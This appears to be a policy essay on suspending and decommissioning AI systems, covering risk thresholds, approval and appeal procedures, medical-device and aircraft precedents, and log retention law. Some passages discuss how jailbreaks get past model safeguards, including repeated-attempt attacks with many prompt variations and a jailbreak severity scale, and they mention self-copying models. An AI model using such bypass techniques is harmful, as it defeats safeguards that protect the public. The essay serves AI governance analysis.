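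The verdict now depends on which number the rule uses:

| Rule | After 20,000 cases | After 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the lower end is above 200 | Keep | Stop |
| Stop if the best estimate is above 200 | Stop | Stop |
| Stop if the upper end is above 200 | Stop | Stop |
| Stop if the best estimate is above the staff's 300 | Keep | Keep |
| Stop if the upper end is above the staff's 300 | Stop | Keep |

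After the larger test, the tool is clearly both over the limit and better than the staff. More data has removed the uncertainty, but it can't determine whether to judge the tool against a fixed limit or by comparing it with the staff.

The choice of number also decides who bears the burden of proof. If the rule uses the lower end, anyone who wants the tool closed must show that it is dangerous, and a hospital can avoid closure of the tool by testing very little. If the rule uses the upper end, the hospital must show that the tool is safe and benefits from testing more. To keep the upper end within a limit of 200 per 100,000, the tool could miss no more than 27 urgent cases in the smaller test, a rate of 135 per 100,000, but could miss 172 in the larger test. Since the hospital and the developer hold the data and control how much testing is done, it makes sense for them to bear the burden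 of proof.

Raman and colleagues mention both the average risk estimate and the upper end of its interval as possible standards. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend more testing with a larger sample. Whoever writes the rule must then specify whether the tool keeps running during the extra tests. For sensitive fields such as healthcare, Raman and colleagues suggest that regulators could forbid uses where the estimates are very uncertain, even before the risk reaches a critical level.

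Upper bounds can mislead as well. The Open University teaches that a one-in-a-million risk figure is typically an upper bound, and that the actual risk is probably much lower and could be zero. Comparing the tool's upper bound with a best estimate for the staff would be unfair, since the staff's error rate might be just as uncertain. A regulator may still favour the older method because people understand its failures better, but it should do so openly.

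The safety part of the EU code of practice, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers that sign the code to include a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that tests missed some of its capabilities, and that people will get around its safeguards. The code also recognises the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. But the margin only has to be "appropriate", and the developer chooses it. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out such margins.

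### Whether one bypass is enough

Some risks never reach zero, and jailbreaks are probably among them, as Anthropic argued when it objected to the June order.

On one view, a narrow bypass does not show that a risk is unmitigable, because it proves only that the residual risk is above zero, and the test is whether that risk is above T. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides jailbreaks into universal ones, narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and minor ones, which unlock requests that the safeguards had blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic classed the bypass that led to the June order as minor. Its new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests. By this account, the risk was small to begin with, and the company could quickly apply a measure against it.

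The opposite view is that attackers do not behave like average users. If a trick works on average once in 1,000 attempts, a criminal who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One bypass suggests that there are others, and for the worst harms a single success may be enough. In early 2025, Raman and colleagues recommended that some thresholds be set without any regard to safeguards, because people could get around virtually all of them. Safeguards have improved since then. According to Anthropic, US government researchers who tested Fable's safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The EU code takes a middle position. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but does not define how robust that is.

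Which view applies depends on what the bypass unlocks. A bypass that reveals a known software flaw is poor grounds for shutdown, while one that reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon could be enough on its own. How fast new bypasses appear also matters. If attackers find a harmful one every three weeks and the developer needs two weeks to block each, the developer could fix every bypass found and its model would still be exposed two-thirds of the time. The residual risk is the harm attackers can do during that time.

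Anthropic has published a draft of the severity scale it promised after the June order, and the draft addresses some of this. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. Raters can increase the score if no fix is likely soon, so the assessment can take account of the time allowed.

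One of the scale's examples is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every security scanner detects it. That is reasonable for a flaw that defenders already know how to find. But the scale shares a weakness with other comparisons, because the same reasoning would lower the score for any dangerous ability once enough other models had it, even if attacks were becoming more common.

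### Rare catastrophes

Averages are a reasonable guide for the triage tool, because missed cases occur every day and the hospital can count them, but a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose one system kills ten people every year, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both kill ten people a year on average. But the first system's operator will notice the deaths and can try to prevent them, while the second system will almost certainly have a perfect record until the disaster.

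A record without disasters is very weak evidence that a system is safe. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 in 100,000, an operator would need about 300,000 years of operation without one, or the same total across many identical systems. In practice, the estimate has to come from models and expert judgement. If that estimate is ten times too low, a predicted average of ten deaths a year is really 100.

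The problem is worse if the possible harm has no limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in an ordinary risk assessment would appear to be infinite. R(m) for any such model would then exceed any T, so none could stay in service. To address this, the paper uses the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which lets a developer stop reducing a risk once further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

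This helps only in part, because if the harm counts as infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the developer can never stop reducing it. ALARP becomes useful again if someone puts a finite value on the harm or sets a probability low enough to accept. Aviation does the latter, with a limit of one in a billion on the chance of a catastrophic failure. An airline cannot offset a higher chance by having fewer minor accidents.

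A rule for dangerous AI models could likewise set two limits, one on average harm and one on the chance of any event above a set size. *Acceptable Misalignment* adds the condition that a residual risk counts as limited only when there are credible limits to the harm the system can do. A triage tool in one hospital easily meets this condition, but a model that can copy itself to other computers may not, however unlikely the worst outcome seems. For such models, an upper bound on the probability of the worst outcome is a safer basis for a decision than a best estimate.

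### What a rule has to specify

For the hospital, a usable rule might look like this:

| What the rule specifies | An invented rule for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| The harm | Urgent cases missed per 100,000, counting cases that the tool passes to staff |
| The tolerance | Never above 500; between 50 and 500, only if the tool does better than staff |
| The time | Three months from the day that monitoring shows a breach, with the tool suspended if staff do better |
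| The cost | Every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit |
| The fallback | Staff performance in the year before the tool arrived |
| The evidence | The upper end of a 95% interval, from at least 100,000 past cases |
| Rare events | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a fault that misses 50 urgent cases in one day |

The rule would also have to cover several risks at once. Suppose 60 of the tool's 250 misses are among patients who speak little English, and these patients make up 5% of all cases. The tool misses them six times as often as other patients, although its total has not changed. Some safety standards let an organisation offset one risk by reducing another. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole frontier model unacceptable. It would be fairer for the hospital to set a separate limit for each large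 group of patients, because a lower total does not help the people the tool keeps missing.

Existing rules do not specify much of what is in this table. OMB gave agencies a deadline but no risk tolerance, the EU code lets developers set their own tolerance, and Article 82 of the AI Act, read literally, allows almost no risk.

No single decision-maker can fill in every row well. The developer is best placed to estimate how long a fix will take, and the operator is best placed to measure the fallback. But because other people bear the harm, a public authority has the best claim to set the tolerance, even if the operator or developer then applies the test.

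## Who approves, how fast, and with what appeal

Even when the rule about unmitigable risk is precise, someone must apply it to a particular system and sign the decision. An emergency stop and permanent decommissioning need different approval rules. Suppose the welfare agency finds on a Friday evening that its screening tool has begun marking eligible families "likely ineligible". If only a committee that meets monthly can stop the tool, hundreds of families may lose their benefits before the next meeting. A duty manager could stop it that night, but should not be able to cancel the contract and dispose of the model because of one alarming report.

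### What each mistake costs

A decision-maker can stop a system that was safe enough, or keep running one that was not. Let p be the chance that a suspected fault is real, C the harm a real fault would do in a week of continued use, and S the cost of a week's suspension. Suspending the system makes sense when

p × C > S

If the fault would do £100,000 of harm to families each week and suspension costs £10,000 in caseworkers' overtime, the agency should suspend the tool once the chance of a real fault exceeds 10%. The agency should expect a manager who follows this rule to suspend a sound tool fairly often.

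Requiring more signatures blocks more unjustified requests, but also more justified ones. Suppose each official approves 90% of justified requests and 20% of unjustified ones, and they judge independently. With one signature, 10% of justified requests fail and 20% of unjustified ones succeed. With three, 27% of justified requests fail and fewer than 1% of unjustified ones succeed.

Which is better depends on the request. Suppose the chance of a real fault is 30%, and there is also a 30% chance that permanent closure is justified. Closing the tool by mistake costs £2 million, the price of rebuilding it, while wrongly refusing to close it costs £100,000 by delaying its replacement. The average cost of mistakes per request is then:

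| Request | One signature | Three signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the tool for a week | £4,100 | £7,400 |
| Restart it for a week | £6,100 | £2,100 |
| Close it permanently | £283,000 | £19,000 |

Stopping should therefore need fewer signatures than restarting, and permanent closure needs the most care. This conclusion assumes that the officials judge independently. If all three rely on the same briefing from the tool's project manager, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the extra signatures will add delay but little protection.

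### A procedure in five stages

These costs suggest the following procedure:

1. One authorised person suspends the system at once. A fault can do harm while a committee looks for a date, and a mistaken suspension is easy to reverse. The authorised person needs a deputy, written grounds for acting and an assurance that nobody will punish an honest false alarm.
2. Reviewers who did not build, buy or suspend the system examine the evidence by a fixed date. The person who stopped it had little time to investigate and now has a reason to defend the decision.
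3. The reviewers hear from the developer, the operator and the people affected. The developer may know of a fix, the operator knows how well the fallback is working, and the people affected know what the errors did to them.
4. A senior body decides whether to decommission the system. It should have the authority to pay for a replacement, because otherwise it may keep a dangerous system simply for lack of an alternative.
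5. Somebody separately approves any restart, after seeing evidence that the fix works. Pressure to resume the service grows with every day of suspension, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

The procedure also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If the suspension lapses automatically, anyone who wants the system back has a reason to delay the review. If it continues indefinitely, the system is in effect decommissioned without approval. A reasonable compromise is to keep the system off but require the senior body to renew the suspension each month and give its reasons.

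### When stopping is itself dangerous

The argument for an easy stop depends on suspension doing little harm. If S is greater than C, stopping does more harm than continuing, even when the fault is certain. For example, the hospital's updated triage tool misses fewer urgent cases than staff would, so stopping it would do more harm than leaving it on. Stopping it at midnight could be worse still, because the hospital would not have extra nurses on duty.

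Or suppose a power company uses AI to balance supply and demand. Switching it off during the evening peak might black out a city, while handing control back to engineers overnight, one district at a time, might cause no trouble.

Requiring more signatures would not solve this problem, because delay is dangerous too. The person on duty needs options besides leaving the system on or shutting it off, such as returning to an earlier version, limiting the system to simple cases or having staff check every output. The organisation should decide in advance which of these is safest at different times of day and rehearse it, because its estimate of S is a guess until it has tried the fallback.

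An operator can exploit this exception by claiming its system is indispensable, as a federal agency can when it asks its chief AI officer for a waiver. Permission to keep running a suspect system should therefore come from someone outside the service, expire soon and require extra precautions.

### Mandatory recall of medical devices

US law has long separated an urgent stop from the decision that follows it. Under *21 CFR Part 810*, the federal regulation on medical device recalls, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to stop distributing a device immediately and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it. The FDA must first give the company an opportunity to consult, and must then find a "reasonable probability" that the device would cause death or serious harm to health. The order must state the FDA's grounds. The company can contest it before the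 FDA decides whether to order a recall, which can mean repairing the device on site or removing it.

| Step | Usual time limit |
|---|---|
| Stop order | Requires immediate action |
| Company requests a hearing | The FDA allows at least 3 working days from receipt |
| Hearing | At least 2 working days after the request and no more than 10 after the order |
| Decision to confirm, change or cancel the order, or require a recall | Within 15 working days of the hearing |
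| Recall order if the company does not contest the stop | Within 15 working days of the stop order |

A company that asks for a hearing could therefore wait 25 working days for a decision, with its device out of use in the meantime. The FDA's commissioner or the official presiding over the hearing can change these time limits. The industry had wanted a faster decision. According to The Gray Sheet's *FDA MANDATORY RECALL DECISION SHOULD BE MADE WITHIN 10 DAYS*, a manufacturers' association objected that the proposed rule set no deadline for the FDA's decision.

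Even the stop order needs several people's agreement. Under the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), a committee evaluates the health hazard, the Chief Counsel's office agrees to the order, and the director of compliance at the FDA's device centre signs it. The manual warns staff not to delay other measures, such as seizing the product, during this review. It also says that a recall should generally be half finished in six weeks and complete within three months.

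The FDA cannot order a device recalled from hospitals if it determines that removing the device would pose a greater health risk than leaving it in use, unless an equivalent is immediately available. Separately, the manual lets the FDA consider "urgent need" requests to keep using a device, case by case. The FDA has granted some of these requests for patients with no alternative, subject to safety precautions. A company may also have to replace its device with a competitor's.

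The FDA's test would be too demanding for some AI systems. The regulation defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not, whereas suspending the benefits tool was worthwhile at a probability of 10%. A model with a 1% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people would not meet the FDA's test, but few people would want to leave it running.

### Emergency orders for aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can move faster. On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost an engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed 15 people, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Flights*. Four days later, the FAA grounded all MD-11s until their owners had inspected and repaired them by a method it approved.

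On 14 November the FAA extended the ban to related models, including the DC-10, because their pylons were similar. The order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), affected 167 US-registered aircraft. The FAA acted before investigators had established why the engine came off, because another detachment could bring down another plane.

An emergency airworthiness directive binds owners and operators as soon as they receive it. According to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, the agency normally publishes the same rule within 30 days in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, to bind everyone else. The public had 45 days after publication to comment on the MD-11 rule, which was already in force.

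The FAA may issue an airworthiness directive without prior public comment only for good cause, usually because waiting would endanger people. A draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* says that officials' own delay is not good cause. Anyone harmed by a directive can challenge it in court. If the court finds that the FAA acted arbitrarily, it can overturn the directive or make the agency start again.

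The FAA takes much longer when there is no emergency. In November 2025 it proposed crack inspections for 471 Boeing 737 Max aircraft, but it did not issue the final rule until August 2026, to take effect in September. *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that nobody had found such cracks in those models, only in similar older ones. A slower procedure was reasonable because the evidence of danger was weaker and Boeing had already told airlines to inspect the planes.

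### One grounding with two endings

The MD-11s stayed on the ground for about six months. FedEx and Boeing developed a new part to correct the flaw, and the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the planes to service. Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that FedEx had to replace a structural component in each plane and give its pilots refresher training. FedEx made a test flight before carrying cargo on the MD-11s again.

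UPS had already retired its MD-11s in January 2026. FedEx wanted to keep flying its own because demand for cargo was rising, and BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reports that FedEx plans to retire them by 2032. The FAA therefore controlled the suspension and the restart, while each airline decided on permanent retirement for itself. This division makes sense when a repair can make the system safe, because the operator can best judge whether the repair is worth the money. If no repair works, the authority has to keep the ban in place whatever the operator prefers.

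In April, after a fatal crash in Louisville, McGarvey (2026), a Kentucky congressman, urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently by emergency directive. He had good reason to worry, but an emergency directive was the wrong way to impose a permanent ban. The existing order already kept the planes on the ground, so the FAA had time to propose a ban and hear objections. If it feared that a restart was too close, it could have delayed approving one until it had considered the comments on the ban.

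Nobody's life depended on these planes, but FedEx still spent $175 million on replacement trucks and aircraft during the suspension, according to Air Data News' *FedEx expects MD-11 fleet return by end of May 2026*. A grounding would be more serious for some communities. Congress requires the FAA to consider remote places in Alaska that people can reach only by air, and under the draft manual, staff are to check whether each directive would interrupt air service to them.

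### Where AI services differ

A model that runs on the developer's own servers can be suspended, and restored if the suspension was a mistake, faster than a product in either of the older industries. But a hospital may lose the service before anyone has warned its staff. The FDA can tell a company to notify every hospital, and the FAA requires airlines to confirm receipt of an emergency directive. An AI developer may not know which hospitals rely on its model, because hospitals can use it through other companies' products.

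If people have downloaded the weights, nobody has a complete list of owners to notify, so an order that binds only those who receive it will miss many of them.

AI systems are also harder to identify than physical products. An FDA order can list model numbers, production lots and serial numbers, but a developer can change an AI service overnight without changing its name. An order should specify the version and say whether it covers models derived from it. The FAA's extension of the MD-11 ban to aircraft with similar pylons is a useful precedent, because models built from the same base may have the same fault.

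Restarting an AI system may require more judgement than approving a mechanical repair. Mechanics can check that they have fitted a new bearing to a pylon, but a developer that retrains a model has to test it on many cases, and the retraining may introduce new errors. Attackers can also look for ways around a new safeguard. A restart approval should therefore require monitoring and set a condition for stopping the model again.

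### What Australia and New Zealand ask for

Government standards for closing a system focus more on carrying out the closure than on deciding whether to close it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers decommissioning in statements 40 to 42.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires an agency decommissioning an AI system to write a plan that identifies which components it will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and why. The agency must also analyse the effects on its operations, its legal duties and the people involved, to find dependencies and ways to keep the service going. It must tell employees, partners and users when and why the system will close and what effects to expect. It must also address their concerns and give them information about alternatives.

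Under the Digital Transformation Agency's Statement 41, an agency shutting down an AI system keeps its compliance records, disables the system's dedicated computing resources and securely wipes or repurposes the equipment. An addendum for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, adds that the agency must shut down each agent's processes and deal with its memory and tools. Statement 42 requires the agency to document the closure fully, including the decisions and lessons learnt, and to give relevant stakeholders a final report.

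These statements assign the duties to "agencies" without identifying who approves the plan, orders the shutdown or signs the final report. The welfare agency could complete every step and still have no record of who decided that families could manage without the tool.

The sequence also suits a planned closure better than an emergency, when the agency may have to stop the tool before it can analyse the effects. Other parts of the standard require business continuity plans for critical systems, a way to return to the last stable version after a failure and a process for handling incidents. An agency that has these ready can suspend a system first and prepare the decommissioning plan afterwards.

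*System Decommissioning* (2025) is the section on closures in New Zealand's information security manual, which covers government information systems in general. It comes from the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), an intelligence agency. It recommends a risk assessment, a plan for moving data and users to a replacement, and a detailed decommissioning plan that includes notices to users and suppliers, a timetable and provision for retraining staff.

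Unlike the Australian statements, the New Zealand manual names a signatory. Each agency's Accreditation Authority should confirm that the closure and the disposal of equipment were secure, then issue a compliance certificate. Because the certificate comes after the closure, it can show that the agency closed the system securely but not that the decision to close it was right. The advice on planning begins "once the decision to decommission a system has been taken", and the section does not specify who takes that decision.

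| Procedure | Who orders the stop | Who decides on a permanent end | Who approves a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device recall | FDA's director of compliance for devices | The FDA can order a recall after a hearing or review; the company decides whether to abandon the product | The FDA, by cancelling or changing its order |
| US emergency aircraft directive | An official in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service | The owner, unless the FAA keeps the ban in place | The manager of the FAA's safety branch approves the method |
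| Australian AI standard, Statements 40 to 42 | No one named | No one named | Not covered |
| New Zealand manual | No one named | No one named; the Accreditation Authority certifies the closure afterwards | Not covered |

Some flexibility is reasonable, since a small agency and a defence ministry have different structures. But a standard could let each agency choose the official and still require it to name that person before the system goes into use.

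### Conflicts of interest

The two American procedures name decision-makers, but they do not remove every conflict of interest. The FDA's device centre both issues the stop order and chooses the hearing officer. A company that prefers a written review gets an even less independent one, because the official who issued the order decides whether to change it. These arrangements are quick, and the officials know the case, but an AI company contesting a politically sensitive order would have good reason to want someone else to decide its appeal.

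The FAA relies partly on the manufacturer. For the grounded planes, a unit inside Boeing could approve some alternative repairs once the FAA had authorised it, provided the repairs met the aircraft's certification requirements. The FAA kept the power to approve the overall inspection method. Such delegation uses the manufacturer's expertise, and an AI regulator would probably need to do the same. But a developer should not approve its own restart when the dispute is about whether its tests are adequate.

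The FAA's draft manual is stricter about private conversations. Staff may consult a manufacturer while preparing a directive, but they must disclose in the public file the substance of what influenced them. They may not share a draft of the rule, partly because this could look like seeking the company's approval. An authority negotiating with an AI developer over a suspended model could do the same, but leave details that would help attackers out of the public file.

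Inside the welfare agency, the manager who bought the screening tool should give evidence but should not chair the review. The same applies to a manager whose budget depends on shutting the tool down.

### A decision-maker who never refuses

An approval stage provides little protection if the official always says yes. Suppose the head of the agency has approved 40 restarts in a row. If one request in ten deserved refusal, the chance that all 40 were sound would be only about 1.5%, so the record would be suspicious. But if engineers drop weak requests before submitting them, all 40 approvals could be justified.

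The agency could test the official by occasionally submitting a request with a serious flaw, such as results from the wrong version of the tool. It could also require the official to write down the grounds for refusal before seeing the results. Neither measure would help an official who sees the flaw but is afraid to refuse because no fallback exists, and who needs a budget for one.

A small number of stop orders is just as hard to interpret. The FAA issued four emergency directives in 2023, according to AviationPros' *What's an Emergency Airworthiness Directive?* (2024), while Pharma Intelligence's *FDA's Present Authority To Require Post-Market Corrective Action* calls mandatory device recall "rarely used". The FDA first gives companies an opportunity to fix a problem, which most probably prefer to a public order. An authority that never used its power could be timid, or the threat of an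 order could be enough to make companies act. Examining the dangerous systems that stayed in use would help show which explanation is right.

### Who may appeal

The developer has the most obvious claim to an appeal, because a stop can ruin its business. It needs to know the grounds in time to answer them. The FDA has to hand over the written material it will rely on at least a day before the hearing. That is very little time for a complicated case, but more than Anthropic says it received in June 2026 before it had to take its models offline.

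An AI decommissioning procedure should give operators a separate right to request limited continued use without having to argue that the order was wrong, because their interests differ from the developer's. A hospital may accept that a model is faulty and still need two weeks to move patients to another service. The FDA's formal hearing is for whoever the order names, usually the company, so a hospital would have to rely on an "urgent need" request.

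Families may disagree about closing the screening tool, since some would lose quick decisions and others have lost benefits because of its mistakes. An appeal process that hears only objections to a shutdown would favour keeping the tool, because the developer and operator can afford lawyers and wrongly refused families usually cannot. Those families should therefore also be able to challenge decisions to keep the tool running or restart it. Reviewers could hear one representative for each affected group to avoid hundreds of identical cases.

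An appeal should not automatically switch the system back on. The medical device stays out of use while the company waits for its hearing, and the MD-11 ban applied while the public commented. But the authority should postpone irreversible steps, such as erasing the last copy of a model, until the appeal is over, unless keeping the copy is itself too dangerous.

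## What happens to logs and user data

When a system is shut down, someone must decide which of its records to erase. Suppose the welfare agency shuts down its screening tool because the tool wrongly refused too many families. Its records describe those families' wages, debts, illnesses and unpaid rent. Privacy law favours erasing these records early, because the agency no longer needs them to run the service. But they may be the only evidence of why the tool refused a particular family, so investigators, courts and the families may need them for years.

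### The case for deleting early and the case for waiting

Deleting data prevents later theft and misuse. The risk of theft may rise after a shutdown, because the staff who looked after the system move to other work while its database stays on a server. Families also gave the agency this information to get help with their rent. If the agency keeps all of it in case it proves useful, somebody will eventually propose a use the families never agreed to, such as fraud checks.

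The logs of a closed AI system are often most damaging to the organisation that closed it. If that organisation can erase them as soon as the service ends, it can destroy evidence against itself and claim to be protecting privacy. The logs may also be needed later, because harm can take years to discover and other agencies using the same tool need to know whether the fault lay in the model or in how caseworkers used it.

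The argument for delaying deletion is stronger for records of decisions than for the other data the system collected. A family may well want proof that it was refused, but also want the agency to erase what the family wrote about a parent's depression.

Investigators can also work from a random sample of applications, but a family that wants to appeal needs its own. Suppose the tool read 40,000 applications and the agency keeps a random 2,000. If 5% of those were wrong refusals, the true rate is probably between 4% and 6%, which is precise enough for most inquiries. But if a family wants to appeal, there is a 95% chance that the agency has erased its application.

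### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose it is processed for requires. The article does not specify a period, so the agency has to choose one and justify it.

*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU, requires an organisation to erase personal data "without undue delay" on several grounds. One is that the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them. The article imposes this duty on the organisation as well as giving individuals a right to erasure, so the agency cannot wait for families to ask before erasing data.

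Ireland's privacy regulator lists the exceptions in the Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The right does not apply where the organisation needs the data for:

- freedom of expression and information;
- a legal obligation, or a task in the public interest or under official authority;
- public health;
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics;
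- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

Each exception covers only what is necessary for its purpose. A likely lawsuit over refusals in one winter would justify keeping the records of those refusals, but not keeping every application the tool processed.

Under Article 18 of the GDPR, people can also require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. They can use this right only if they learn of the deletion before it happens.

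The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the EU declaration of conformity available to authorities for ten years, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 18*. The ten years start when the system goes on the market or into service, so the duty can end while the system is still in use.

Logs have a much shorter minimum retention period. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that the developer must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on the operator.

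Both duties apply unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR makes an exception for legal obligations, so each law has an exception for the other. The most natural reading is that an organisation can refuse to erase a log in the first six months unless a more specific rule requires erasure, and that it needs a separate justification to keep the log longer.

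None of these AI Act duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Commission's proposed postponement. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. The retention periods did not change. If an agency shuts down a benefits tool before December 2027, only the GDPR and national law determine what happens to its logs.

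The amending regulation also covers sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, that an organisation uses to test a system for bias. The organisation must delete these data when it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first. If it shuts the system down because it cannot correct the bias, the end of the retention period is the only deadline for deletion, so it should set that date before testing starts.

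The regulation also creates a form of legal hold by letting the European Commission's AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents that the office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. To preserve the data of a benefits tool from a small software company, the national authority or a court would have to rely on other powers.

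### A system sold in January 2028 and shut down in June 2029

Suppose a company puts a new benefits assistant into service on 10 January 2028. The assistant interviews applicants by chat and then marks their applications. The AI Act lists this use as high-risk, so the Act's duties apply from the first day. The developer runs the assistant on its own servers, and the agency closes it on 30 June 2029 because nobody can reduce its errors far enough. Suppose also that national law requires the agency to keep benefit decisions for six years.

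On 1 August 2029, forty families sue over applications that the agency refused between November 2028 and March 2029. The court orders the agency and the developer to keep everything relevant to any application refused in those five months.

| Record | Who holds it | Ordinary end date | What the legal hold changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Developer | Six months after each conversation; 30 December 2029 for the last ones | Surviving logs of the disputed applications stay until the case ends |
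| Account data, such as logins and contact details | Agency | 30 September 2029, after three months in which applicants can download their data | The agency keeps the details of people it refused in those months |
| Decision records | Agency | Six years after each decision; 30 June 2035 for the last ones | They stay longer if the case is still open |
| Technical documentation | Developer | 10 January 2038 | It stays longer if the case is still open |
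| Incident files | Agency and developer | 30 June 2035, which they chose to match the decision records | They stay longer if the case is still open |

The agency and developer had to choose a date for the incident files because Articles 18, 19 and 26 set no specific period for them.

The hold comes too late for some of the families. If the developer deletes each log after exactly six months, by 1 August it has erased the conversations from November, December and January. A family refused in November can still obtain the decision but not the conversation that led to it. If the developer had stopped deleting logs on the day of the shutdown, it would have saved the January conversations. If it had stopped on 1 April, when monitoring first revealed the fault, it would have saved all five months. An organisation should therefore pause routine deletion as soon as it suspects a serious fault, without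 waiting for a lawsuit or even a decision to close the system.

A hold also has to end. If the case closes on 15 March 2031, the conversation logs will be well past their ordinary deletion date, so the developer should erase them promptly unless they are needed for another case. The decision records stay until 2035 under the six-year rule. If a family had asked the agency in 2030 to erase the family's records, the agency could have refused for those covered by the lawsuit but would still have had to consider the request for the rest.

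### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A legal hold can be much broader than this. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to build AI products. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even if a user had asked OpenAI to delete the data or a privacy law might require its deletion.

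OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep them for users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and for many businesses that connected their own software to its models. The order did not affect Enterprise and Edu accounts, or businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI stores no prompts or answers.

The newspaper worried that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats. If so, ordinary deletion would remove the most useful evidence, and the remaining chats would be a misleading sample.

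OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people uninvolved in the case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that conversations with an AI should have protection similar to conversations with a lawyer or doctor. One user tried to intervene and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected this description because a private company was keeping the data for the limited purpose of a lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in June 2025.

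OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving data from accounts that the news organisations identified. In November, Wang ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

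The newspaper had a good reason to ask for a hold, but this one was broader than necessary. To find out whether people were deleting evidence, OpenAI could have kept a random sample of the chats that users deleted, along with any that reproduced passages from the newspaper's articles. A judge could reasonably freeze everything for two or three weeks while such a filter was designed and then narrow the order, but a freeze of four and a half months is harder to justify.

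The order also made it harder for OpenAI to comply with the GDPR. The regulation's exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member state law, so an American court order does not qualify by itself. OpenAI could still have relied on the exception for legal claims, but would have had to show that it needed each European user's data for that purpose.

ChatGPT stayed in service throughout. If OpenAI had been closing it, the order would have been even more disruptive, because the company would have had to keep private conversations in secure storage for a product that no longer earned money.

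### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Developers may also keep logs to detect misuse, even if no one has sued. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the rule hurt it with customers, but said it needed the data to study and counter jailbreaks.

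Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. By default, its staff cannot read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in particular circumstances, such as when a conversation has been flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Keeping logs for thirty days may be enough to spot an attack, but it is short for investigating a shutdown. The US government's order took both models offline on 12 June, so Anthropic would ordinarily have erased the last of these business logs around 12 July. Access to Fable began returning on 1 July, before any had expired. If the suspension had lasted two weeks longer, most of the evidence of how businesses had used the models could have been erased while the models were still offline. An authority that suspends a model should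 therefore order a hold on the relevant logs the same day.

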